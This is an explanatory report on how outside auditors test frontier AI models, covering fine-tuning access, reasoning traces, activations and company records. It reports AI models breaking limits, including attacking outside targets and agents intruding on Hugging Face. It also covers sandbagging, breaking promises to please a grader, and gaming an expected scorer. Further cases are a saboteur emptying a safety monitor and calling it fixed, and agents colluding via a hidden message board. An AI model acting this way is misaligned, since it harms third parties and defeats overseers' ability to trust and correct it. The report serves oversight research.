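AISI's work on Astra is an example of a test of inclination. OpenAI reports that AISI gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Nobody asked it to attack outside targets. When the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip harmful code into somebody else's software project. When the ban was more explicit, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.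 AISI could not tell how much Astra's suspicion that the targets were simulated affected these results.

To test whether a model respects restrictions, the auditor needs the model that customers will get, with its learned refusals intact. The external filters are better switched off, since they might block an action before the auditor could see what the model was going to do. OpenAI used this setup in its own tests of whether Astra respects restrictions.

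## Letting auditors fine-tune the model

Fine-tuning access lets the auditor choose what the model is trained to do, whereas the developer makes that choice for a helpful-only model. The auditor sends the developer either a set of examples, such as questions with good answers, or a scoring rule that rewards some answers more than others. The developer's servers copy the model and adjust the copy's weights to make answers that resemble the examples or score well more likely. To save computing power, the servers may instead keep the copied weights fixed and train a small set of extra numbers used alongside them. The auditor then tests the copy and compares it with the unchanged original.

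### Grades of fine-tuning access

The simplest kind of access is a commercial fine-tuning service. OpenAI opened one in August 2023, and thousands of organisations used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. The customer supplies the data, but the company decides which models and training methods to offer. By 2026 the choice was narrow. A customer in the company forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* listed only versions of GPT-4.1 for training on examples and o4-mini for training on rewards.

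OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would restrict its self-serve fine-tuning service. The forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* reproduces the email to customers. Existing active users can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and the models they have trained will run until OpenAI retires the underlying model. After 6 January, uninvited researchers will have no self-service way to fine-tune a closed OpenAI model.

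An invited auditor can ask for more than the commercial fine-tuning service offers, such as an unreleased checkpoint or a different training objective. Some of this work can also run on the developer's servers, as Charnock and colleagues note, so the developer can still see the auditor's data and stop a training job it dislikes.

An auditor who holds the weights can train the model towards any behaviour, for as long as their budget allows, without telling the developer. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, whose weights are available to download, but auditors hardly ever hold the weights of a closed model. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* summarises an August 2026 report whose thirty authors knew of no outside evaluator who had received a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that test questions could be kept from its developer.

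### Finding ability that a model hides

If an auditor suspects that Heron is sandbagging, they can train a copy on a correct answer and see whether its score jumps. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a contest between two teams of researchers, most of whom worked at AISI.

The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which were sandbagging (hiding their ability). The red team had trained two of the models to sandbag by imitating the mistakes of a much smaller model unless the input contained a password, which the red team could use to prove that the ability was still there. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

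The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many kinds of test | 25% | 96% |
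| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly at first and two at the end, which Taylor and colleagues describe as worse than chance. Before it could train the models, the team was confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy.

The blue team exposed Cedar by fine-tuning it on a single correct solution written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose most on the tests where it had been hiding the most ability. The team ran out of time to do the same with Oak on hacking tasks. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points, which they believe would have been enough to catch it. Training Oak on other kinds of task had not helped, so an auditor who trains a model on chemistry questions can't assume that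 this will also reveal hidden hacking ability.

Harmless models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, which kept the blue team convinced that it was a sandbagger. Most of the models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses after seeing one winning game, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Removing it is enough for many audits. If Heron's virology score rises from 30% to 60% after one example, the auditor should use the 60% when judging the danger, whether Heron was hiding the ability or had misunderstood the format. The auditor would need better evidence to conclude that Heron was sandbagging.

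The contest may also make training look more effective than it would be in a real audit. A password-locked model has only learned to underperform when the password is missing, whereas a model with its own reasons for hiding an ability might perform well whenever it suspected training and underperform elsewhere. Under reward-based training, it could avoid ever producing the good answers that training would reward. The contest had only one blue team and five models (a practice round used another five), so it can't provide a reliable error rate.

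### Finding out whom a model is trying to please

Suppose Heron keeps its promises in every test. It may do so because its developers want honesty, or because it expects a grader, the automated process that scores its answers, to reward honesty. The two motives produce the same behaviour until the grader rewards something different from what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to create such a conflict.

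Højmark and colleagues taught models about a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership by training copies of each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. If the conflict were only described in the prompt, a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how any AI had behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

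Both copies then took a coding test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish the job only by breaking the promise. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

*gap = promise-breaking when the grader wants completion − promise-breaking when the grader wants honesty*

The researchers did this with an early and a late checkpoint from one training run of OpenAI's o3. The late checkpoint's copies broke the promise 87% and 9% of the time, a gap of 78 percentage points, compared with 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points, for the early checkpoint's copies. The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader would reward. A test about falsifying reports gave a similar pattern. The training run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so these percentages don't describe the o3 that customers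 used.

A larger experiment used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. It set four parties against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The researchers trained 36 copies of each of four checkpoints, to cover six pairs, three style choices and both directions of each conflict. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models' preference for the grader grew as training went on, while their preferences among the other three parties changed much less. The growth was clear on some tests and doubtful on others.

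The method requires the parties to have opposing wishes. In early trials, the documents described only one party's taste, and models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that adopted the grader's favourite style might therefore have been trying to please the user.

To check the measurement, the researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please a known party, and the method usually identified that party. It failed mainly on the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. Redwood Research also supplied two models it had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one point of style, the average shift towards the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the ordinary one. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, it was 15 points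 for the cheating version and 2 for the ordinary one.

### The worst case for gpt-oss

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't stop anyone from retraining it, so a test of the released version misses much of the danger. For this reason, OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes these experiments, which assumed a skilled adversary with good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

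On one set of questions about biological threats, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version beat the expert baseline of about 20%, but it still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger threshold. Training barely improved the model's hacking, and neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

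Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real adversary might do better, because their specialist datasets were small and they gave gpt-oss only basic tools. But they compared it with rival open-weight models that they hadn't retrained, so it probably looked more dangerous by comparison than it was.

The outside reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. OpenAI gave them a draft of the paper, details of the training data and a one-hour meeting with the researchers. According to METR (2025), OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

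Several of the changes concerned the models' ability to find and fix mistakes in laboratory procedures. This skill mattered because the test of it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. OpenAI added training data on the skill and built a new test from procedures that scientists had used but that weren't available online. It also corrected an existing test that had overstated the models' ability, and reran every model. It updated a virology test, stated its assumptions about the adversary more clearly and reported refusals separately from wrong answers. It declined to use a stronger method of choosing among several attempts on every test, because it expected little benefit.

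METR's remaining complaint was about the danger threshold. It had asked for clear criteria for calling a model "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. METR could therefore judge whether OpenAI had seriously tried to bring out dangerous abilities, but not how close the result had come to the threshold. When OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication, it asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, and METR did.

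### Whether outsiders should run the experiment

OpenAI's reason for choosing a review is partly convincing: few outsiders have the equipment and skill for such large experiments. If an auditor with $50,000 had failed to make gpt-oss dangerous, that would have been weak evidence about what an adversary with $1 million could do. The reviewers' advice, by contrast, improved an attempt that used OpenAI's own training system.

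But a review leaves the company in control of the evidence. The transcripts that METR lists among its materials came from an earlier experiment on o4-mini. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the recommendations, and METR judged the follow-up largely by reading the published paper. SecureBio partly checked the results by running its own tests on the retrained model. It found that the model scored about as well as o3 on average, although the model card rates it below o3 for reliability and depth. SecureBio's tests could confirm what OpenAI's version could do, but not whether another team would have produced a more dangerous one.

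A small independent experiment can be valuable if it succeeds, because an auditor who reached a dangerous level on a modest budget would refute the company's claim, however much the company spent on its own attempt.

Outsiders also have more of the necessary skill than OpenAI implied. Højmark and colleagues used Tinker, a commercial training service, for their work on gpt-oss-120b, and Redwood Research trained its cheating models itself. These jobs were smaller than OpenAI's, but a company can also lend its equipment. In the o3 study, Apollo Research came up with the idea and OpenAI's staff did most of the training. OpenAI could have arranged something similar for gpt-oss, with METR choosing the data and the objective and OpenAI's engineers running the training. The auditor would still have to trust the company to run the training honestly, and the model's release might have to wait.

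OpenAI therefore has good reason not to expect outsiders to repeat the whole experiment alone, but that reason does little to justify having no experiment that outsiders direct, especially when the company can't withdraw the weights once it has released them.

### What a fine-tuned copy proves about the original

Fine-tuning a copy of a model directly tests what users could turn it into. If a retrained gpt-oss can do something dangerous, anyone with the weights and similar resources could train it to do the same. As with red-teaming, failing to produce a dangerous capability proves much less. For a closed model that customers can't fine-tune, the test mainly shows what a thief could do with stolen weights.

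It is harder to tell whether the original model already had an ability, because training can teach as well as reveal. One example is too little to teach a model virology, so a large jump in its score after training on one suggests that it already had most of the knowledge. That inference fails for noughts and crosses and, less obviously, for Oak. The password raised Oak's hacking score by only 13 points, while training raised it by 35, so the gain from training overstated Oak's hidden ability. An auditor can give the same training to a model known to be honest and compare the gains, but Taylor and colleagues found that different harmless models respond differently.

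Claims about motives also assume that the training changed nothing that matters except the model's beliefs. In the o3 study, it clearly had other effects. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promises much less often than the original, probably because the documents had made honesty more prominent. The 40% and 24% are therefore poor estimates of how often the original would lie. The gap between them is more trustworthy because both copies were trained on similar documents, and the growth of the gap from one checkpoint to the next is more trustworthy still. Højmark and colleagues concluded that better learning of the documents at later checkpoints did not explain the growth, but they did not compare the originals with the copies on a broad range of unrelated tasks.

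They also had to revise the documents and the training method many times before the measurement worked reliably. An auditor who used the method on Heron and found no gap would not know whether Heron had no special motive to please its grader or the documents had failed to change its beliefs. To find out, the auditor would first need to show that the method can detect the motive in a copy of Heron deliberately trained to have it.

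## Reading a model's reasoning and internal activity

Auditors can also look for a hidden motive without retraining the model, by examining its reasoning trace, word probabilities, activations or weights. One odd answer from a real model shows how much these sources differ.

### One suspicious answer

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test that Anthropic's researchers ran on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model's instructions required it to report results accurately but described the tool's output as hidden from the user. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

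A customer would have seen a correct answer, but an auditor who knew the tool was rigged would have seen that Opus 4.6 misreported a result. The auditor would want to know whether the model simply trusted its own arithmetic or was willing to hide evidence from the user.

The reasoning trace could settle the matter quickly if the model had written that the tool must be wrong. If the trace doesn't mention the tool's figure, the auditor learns little, because the model could have noticed the conflict without writing about it.

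Word probabilities show what else the model might have written. Suppose it gave 491 a probability of 97% and 492, the tool's figure, 3%. The auditor would know that the model was very unlikely to write the tool's figure, though not why. Probabilities also make rare behaviour easier to measure. If a model would give a certain one-word answer once in 2,000 attempts, an auditor can read that rate directly instead of asking the question thousands of times.

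Activations can bring auditors closer to an explanation, but they must first be translated into words. The researchers used a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two modified copies of the model. One copy turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. The descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then went back to that figure. References to deception appeared only when the model wrote its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch while answering and had not planned to deceive anyone.

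Whoever holds a model's weights can run experiments on the whole model, though nobody can read the weights directly. Anthropic's researchers used gradients to trace which features (recognisable patterns in the activations) had pushed the answer towards 491. A feature for numbers ending in 91 had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92, which fits the autoencoder's explanation. An auditor who received only a feed of activations could not have made this check. They also could not have built the autoencoder the way Anthropic did, because both of its halves start as copies of the model.

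The check was worth making because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoders' descriptions often contained false details about the text the model was reading, although the general themes were usually right. An auditor can catch a made-up quotation by looking at the text, but a made-up motive is much harder to catch.

### How far to trust a reasoning trace

Auditors can read a reasoning trace directly, and Charnock and colleagues point out that it can help them tell a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real lack of ability. But the trace may not be a truthful record. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if someone reading it can catch bad behaviour. A trace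 that leaves out most of the computation could still contain an admission of bad behaviour.

In one simple test, Opus 4.6 did not mention what had influenced its answers. When researchers asked it for a random odd number, it always gave one. After they added a line of code to its instructions indicating that even numbers would earn a reward, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The effect was brittle, and how faithfully a model's stated reasoning reflects its influences seems to depend on the set-up in general. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that faithfulness changes with the way a model receives hints about what somebody prefers.

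Traces can still expose a model that isn't trying to hide. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated tester generated about 2,100 conversations, and one of Anthropic's researchers, given two hours to work out which models were saboteurs, identified all five correctly. One saboteur referred in its reasoning to its "actual hidden goal". Another, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the monitor was fixed.

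The automated tester's reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the worst examples got lost among thousands of milder ones. The researcher found the others by reading the conversations with the highest scores for bad behaviour. But nobody had trained these models to conceal their actions. A clean trace is fairly weak evidence that a model has no problem, though an incriminating one is good evidence that it does.

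### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

A reasoning trace that shows no sign of misbehaviour is especially hard to interpret if the model may have recognised the test. This concern motivates Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026).

Some of its evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the reasoning of the company's o3 model. Removing passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. These results are good evidence that suspicion changes behaviour, at least in o3. They support the case for white-box access less strongly, because editing a model's reasoning doesn't require its activations or weights. A developer could let auditors do it over an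 ordinary connection to its servers.

The argument for giving auditors access to activations is that a model may suspect it is being tested without saying so in its reasoning trace. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which found signs of unspoken suspicion at a rate of 6.5% and written suspicion at 0.8%. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports higher rates for Opus 4.6 during tests. Descriptions of the model's activations showed awareness of a test in 16% of runs of an exercise on destructive coding, where the model never mentioned a test in writing, and on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark. The figure was under 1% in real conversations.

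To produce these figures, the researchers sampled activations at 50 random points in each conversation and counted the conversation if any of the descriptions referred to a test. They checked the method by steering the model towards or away from suspicion, and by rewriting the tests to look more realistic. The figures mostly moved in the expected direction, so the method probably detects something real, but it doesn't reliably measure how much suspicion there is. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method found suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it.

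Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume models always recognise black-box tests and that this materially affects the results. This assumption is a sensible precaution, but the evidence doesn't show that it is always true. On 6 of the 16 tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, the autoencoder flagged no more than 5% of conversations, close to the 4% it flagged in ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic.

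Under the proposal, evaluators would get access to at least raw reasoning traces, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools, and activations. Under its parity principle, if a developer steers its model to suppress suspicion during its own tests, outside evaluators could do the same, unless the developer can show that the access is unnecessary or that something else works as well. Apollo Research suggests isolated testing environments for the sensitive parts.

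The request for steering is the hardest to refuse, because a company that steers its model in its own safety tests has already accepted that tests without steering may not be enough. The case for providing activations by default depends more on whether auditors can learn anything from them. Researchers have tested that mainly on models in which they had planted something to find.

### The search for a hidden objective

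*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human auditors could uncover a secret goal in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to the study, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. An auditor might easily notice the chocolate, but to win they had to discover that the model was exploiting what it believed were errors in its own scoring.

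Four teams investigated the model. Three could examine its weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it did not find the objective. Goyal and colleagues cite this contrast as evidence on the value of access.

The methods included searching the training data, examining activations with a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activations down into features), and using unusual prompts. When prompted to write the *user's* next message, the model revealed something about the scoring errors in 1.2% of attempts. When prompted to continue a passage about "the assistant", it did so in 11.4%.

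The result supports giving auditors deeper access, but it can't show whether the weights, the training data or both mattered, because the losing team had neither. Only four teams took part, and human auditors can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents that won the same game in 13% of runs, or 42% when another process pooled the findings of many agents. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. These rates may overstate the agents' ability, since Anthropic had also used the game to develop them.

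Access to the model's internals was hard to separate from access to its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the earlier agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may have partly been an indirect way to search the training data. That would be a serious weakness in a real audit, where the data that caused a problem might be rare or might not exist in any one place.

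Without any training data, agents equipped with a natural language autoencoder won between 12% and 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. But the researchers had an advantage that a real auditor would lack. Earlier research had already found a feature for the scoring errors in one of the model's layers (the successive stages in which it processes text), and the researchers trained the autoencoder on that layer. Autoencoders trained on a later layer described some of the model's odd preferences but not the motive behind them.

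Agents that could search only the early training documents outperformed agents that could search the full collection. Those with full access expected the problem to lie in the later stages of training and spent most of their time there.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the experiment's target from Llama 3.3, an open-weight model. After they trained it to resist interrogation, the unusual prompts that had worked for Marks and colleagues almost always failed. They did find an internal feature that became active when the model added pointless decimal places or recommended films for no reason. They didn't run the game with human teams, so they could not tell whether this feature would have led anyone to the objective.

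### When internal tools don't help

A much larger comparison was less favourable to white-box tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3. An AI agent investigated each version with different tools and could make up to ten guesses.

With only a chat window, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% without using the model's internals. In this tool, a helper model wrote varied opening passages, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. A tool that wrote the beginning of the target's answer and let the target finish it did almost as well. Both count as black-box methods, but an ordinary chat window offers neither.

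The white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. On targets with the stronger concealment training, the agent's success rate was nearly four percentage points lower with the tools than with the chat window alone.

The agent struggled partly because it couldn't use what it found. One target cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder gave a strong hint by picking out features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Other tools misled it. When researchers steered a target's activations towards honesty, the target often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. An auditor given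 the steering access that Apollo Research asks for would need to guard against such false confessions, for example by comparing the results with those from random steering of equal strength.

Internal tools did relatively well in one case where the target model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with the chat window and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 of 16 when it wrote the beginning of the target's answers. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools.

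Human auditors have had similar difficulties. In the sandbagging contest run by Taylor and colleagues, the blue team trained probes, small classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models but also flagged harmless models that behaved oddly, and the team struggled to decide when to trust the probes.

All these experiments used planted behaviours, so the researchers knew the right answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary greatly with how researchers trained the target model, and that it is unclear whether the results carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a good test model should also look natural in its activations, and lists Marks and colleagues among those who measured only whether the planted behaviour appeared.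 If planting a behaviour leaves unusual marks inside a model, tools that read its internal activity will look more effective in these games than in a real audit.

### Access, data and computing power together

Auditing games compare a few combinations of access. Goyal and colleagues instead jointly varied, for three tasks, how much of the model an auditor could see, how many queries or transcripts the auditor had, and how large a detector the auditor could train.

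The measure for two of the tasks is the AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest replies score 0.6 and 0.2. The detector ranks the lie higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest reply, so its AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

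The lie-detection experiments used four open-weight language models with between 24 and 72 billion weights. The models answered true-or-false questions, sometimes after being told to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The detector received the question and the reply but not the instructions. A "hidden layer" here means the activations from one stage of the model's processing.

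| What the detector could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Adding one hidden layer therefore improved detection slightly more than 2,900 extra transcripts did. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score on average, and making the detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Results differed widely between models. Using only the text of the reply, the detector scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, which was also the only model where deeper layers kept helping.

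The detectors were much worse at recognising unfamiliar lies. With all the data and every available layer, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The unfamiliar lies included denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, and giving such a user a different answer from the usual one. On that last kind, detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts of the familiar lies often made the detectors slightly worse at recognising unfamiliar ones, probably because they were learning to recognise a model following an instruction to lie.

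Even a detector that scores 0.98 can produce mostly false alarms when lies are rare. It might catch 90% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. Among 10,000 replies containing ten lies, it would catch nine lies and raise about 500 false alarms.

In the second task, auditors had to catch a developer who swaps in the model's response to a different input. With only yes-or-no predictions, they did no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). Adding the raw score behind each prediction raised the average AUROC by 0.08, and adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it contains information about the input that is lost in later layers. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

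The third task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points with reasonably large detectors, while more access cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

The tiny classifiers in the second and third tasks can't show how many queries or layers an auditor would need to catch a company faking a frontier model's output. The language models are more realistic, but the auditor in that experiment started with transcripts labelled as honest or dishonest, and an auditor of a new model wouldn't have reliable labels like these. Goyal and colleagues also didn't test gradients, access to the weights or questions chosen in response to earlier answers, so their results don't show that a few activations can replace those.

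### What access rules should ask for

A rule that simply requires "white-box access" would give some auditors more than they can use and others less than they need. Goyal and colleagues recommend specifying access, data and computing power together for each purpose of an audit. If the auditor has to confirm that the outputs are genuine, the rule should require access to activations from near the input as well as the output. If the auditor is investigating a suspected hidden objective, it should require access to training data as well as internals.

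Access rules should let auditors choose which layers to read and change that choice during the audit. Companies could reasonably cite the lie-detection results to argue for offering a single layer, but the search for a hidden objective depended on which layer the auditor read, and an auditor of a new model won't know in advance which one to choose. The rules should also allow simpler techniques that worked well in these experiments, such as editing a reasoning trace, writing the start of an answer and having the model continue plain text. Developers have little reason to withhold these from an invited auditor, since none of them reveals the model's internals.

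The larger gap in the evidence is that nearly everything public about the activations of closed frontier models comes from the companies that own them, while outsiders have worked mostly with open models. A developer could narrow this gap by planting behaviours in copies of a current model and having several outside teams with different levels of access search for them. Anthropic has done part of this with its saboteurs, but the auditor was one of its own researchers and worked from transcripts.

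## Access to training records, logs and staff

Even with complete access to a model's weights, auditors need the company's records or staff to answer some questions. If Heron sometimes fakes its results, an auditor can measure how often by testing it. But testing won't show whether Heron learned to do this from a faulty scoring rule, whether it has already faked results in the company's own research, or whether an engineer reported the problem in March and got no reply.

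The simplest way to investigate such questions is to read documents and interview staff. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, the company shared existing internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of a later Anthropic report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, along with a draft of the company's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR collected similar private information from several developers for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

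Access to internal documents and staff interviews is easy to provide, and it can show that a public summary doesn't match the documents behind it. But the company chooses most of the documents, and interviews depend on employees' memory and candour. An auditor who wants to know what happened needs the raw records and some way to tell whether they are complete.

### The Hugging Face investigation

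METR and Redwood Research had much richer material when they investigated OpenAI's agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Early that month, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a string of data, called a flag, as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the targets were unintentionally impossible to break into that way.

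OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all fetched software from the same internal server. Agents stuck on impossible tasks discovered they could use the server's cache as a message board. METR found that about 1,200 agents had posted roughly 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July, many of them about ways to cheat.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained legitimately. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had built no such check. Hundreds of agents tried to find ways to fool the scorer they expected, and some turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how it worked. One agent found working login details on the open internet, and another ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in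 the attack.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no pre-release test would have covered them. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Sol on 26 June, less than two weeks before the message board appeared. Tests that run one copy at a time would be unlikely to show how a model behaves after it interacts with a thousand others. Apollo Research argues that tests of final checkpoints could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development.

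The seven questions in the investigators' agreement with OpenAI were:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did they have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- How did they work together?
- Did the design of ExploitGym contribute?

The first six resemble questions METR had published the day before the agreement in a post on how outsiders could investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the last one.

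The agents' raw reasoning was most useful for understanding their motive. Their main goal was to understand the scorer, with stealing answers less important. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help their "peers". Someone who saw the intrusion only from Hugging Face's side would probably have guessed a different motive.

### How the investigators checked the records

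OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection left out agents that used the message board without attacking anyone, so it couldn't show how common the attack was. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had interacted with the board, whatever they did afterwards. Some transcripts were in both sets.

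The investigators then tested the collection for gaps by drawing 100 board messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small pieces missing, so they had records of a little over 90% of that activity. Other auditors could use the same method to find gaps in one set of logs by checking it against another. But OpenAI supplied both sets here, so the check protects better against carelessness than against deliberate concealment.

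The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the data. They could not retrieve anything from OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not query the prototype either, which would mean the investigators were no more restricted than staff in this respect.

The investigators did most of their reading through AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Sol made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

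A model from another developer would have had less of a conflict, although OpenAI might have refused to send its transcripts to a rival's servers. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that problem. Either way, the investigators needed more time. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

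### What the investigation left out

Under the agreement, the investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs were also out of scope.

Some of the questions the investigators left out matter more than the ones they answered. OpenAI has said publicly that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. On 26 June, agents gained full administrative control of the shared software server. The investigators had agreed not to assess the company's response, so they did not examine who noticed these events at the time or what those people did about them.

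One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many of them accepted assignments from strangers on the board. The researchers could not investigate this possibility, which would require looking at the training data.

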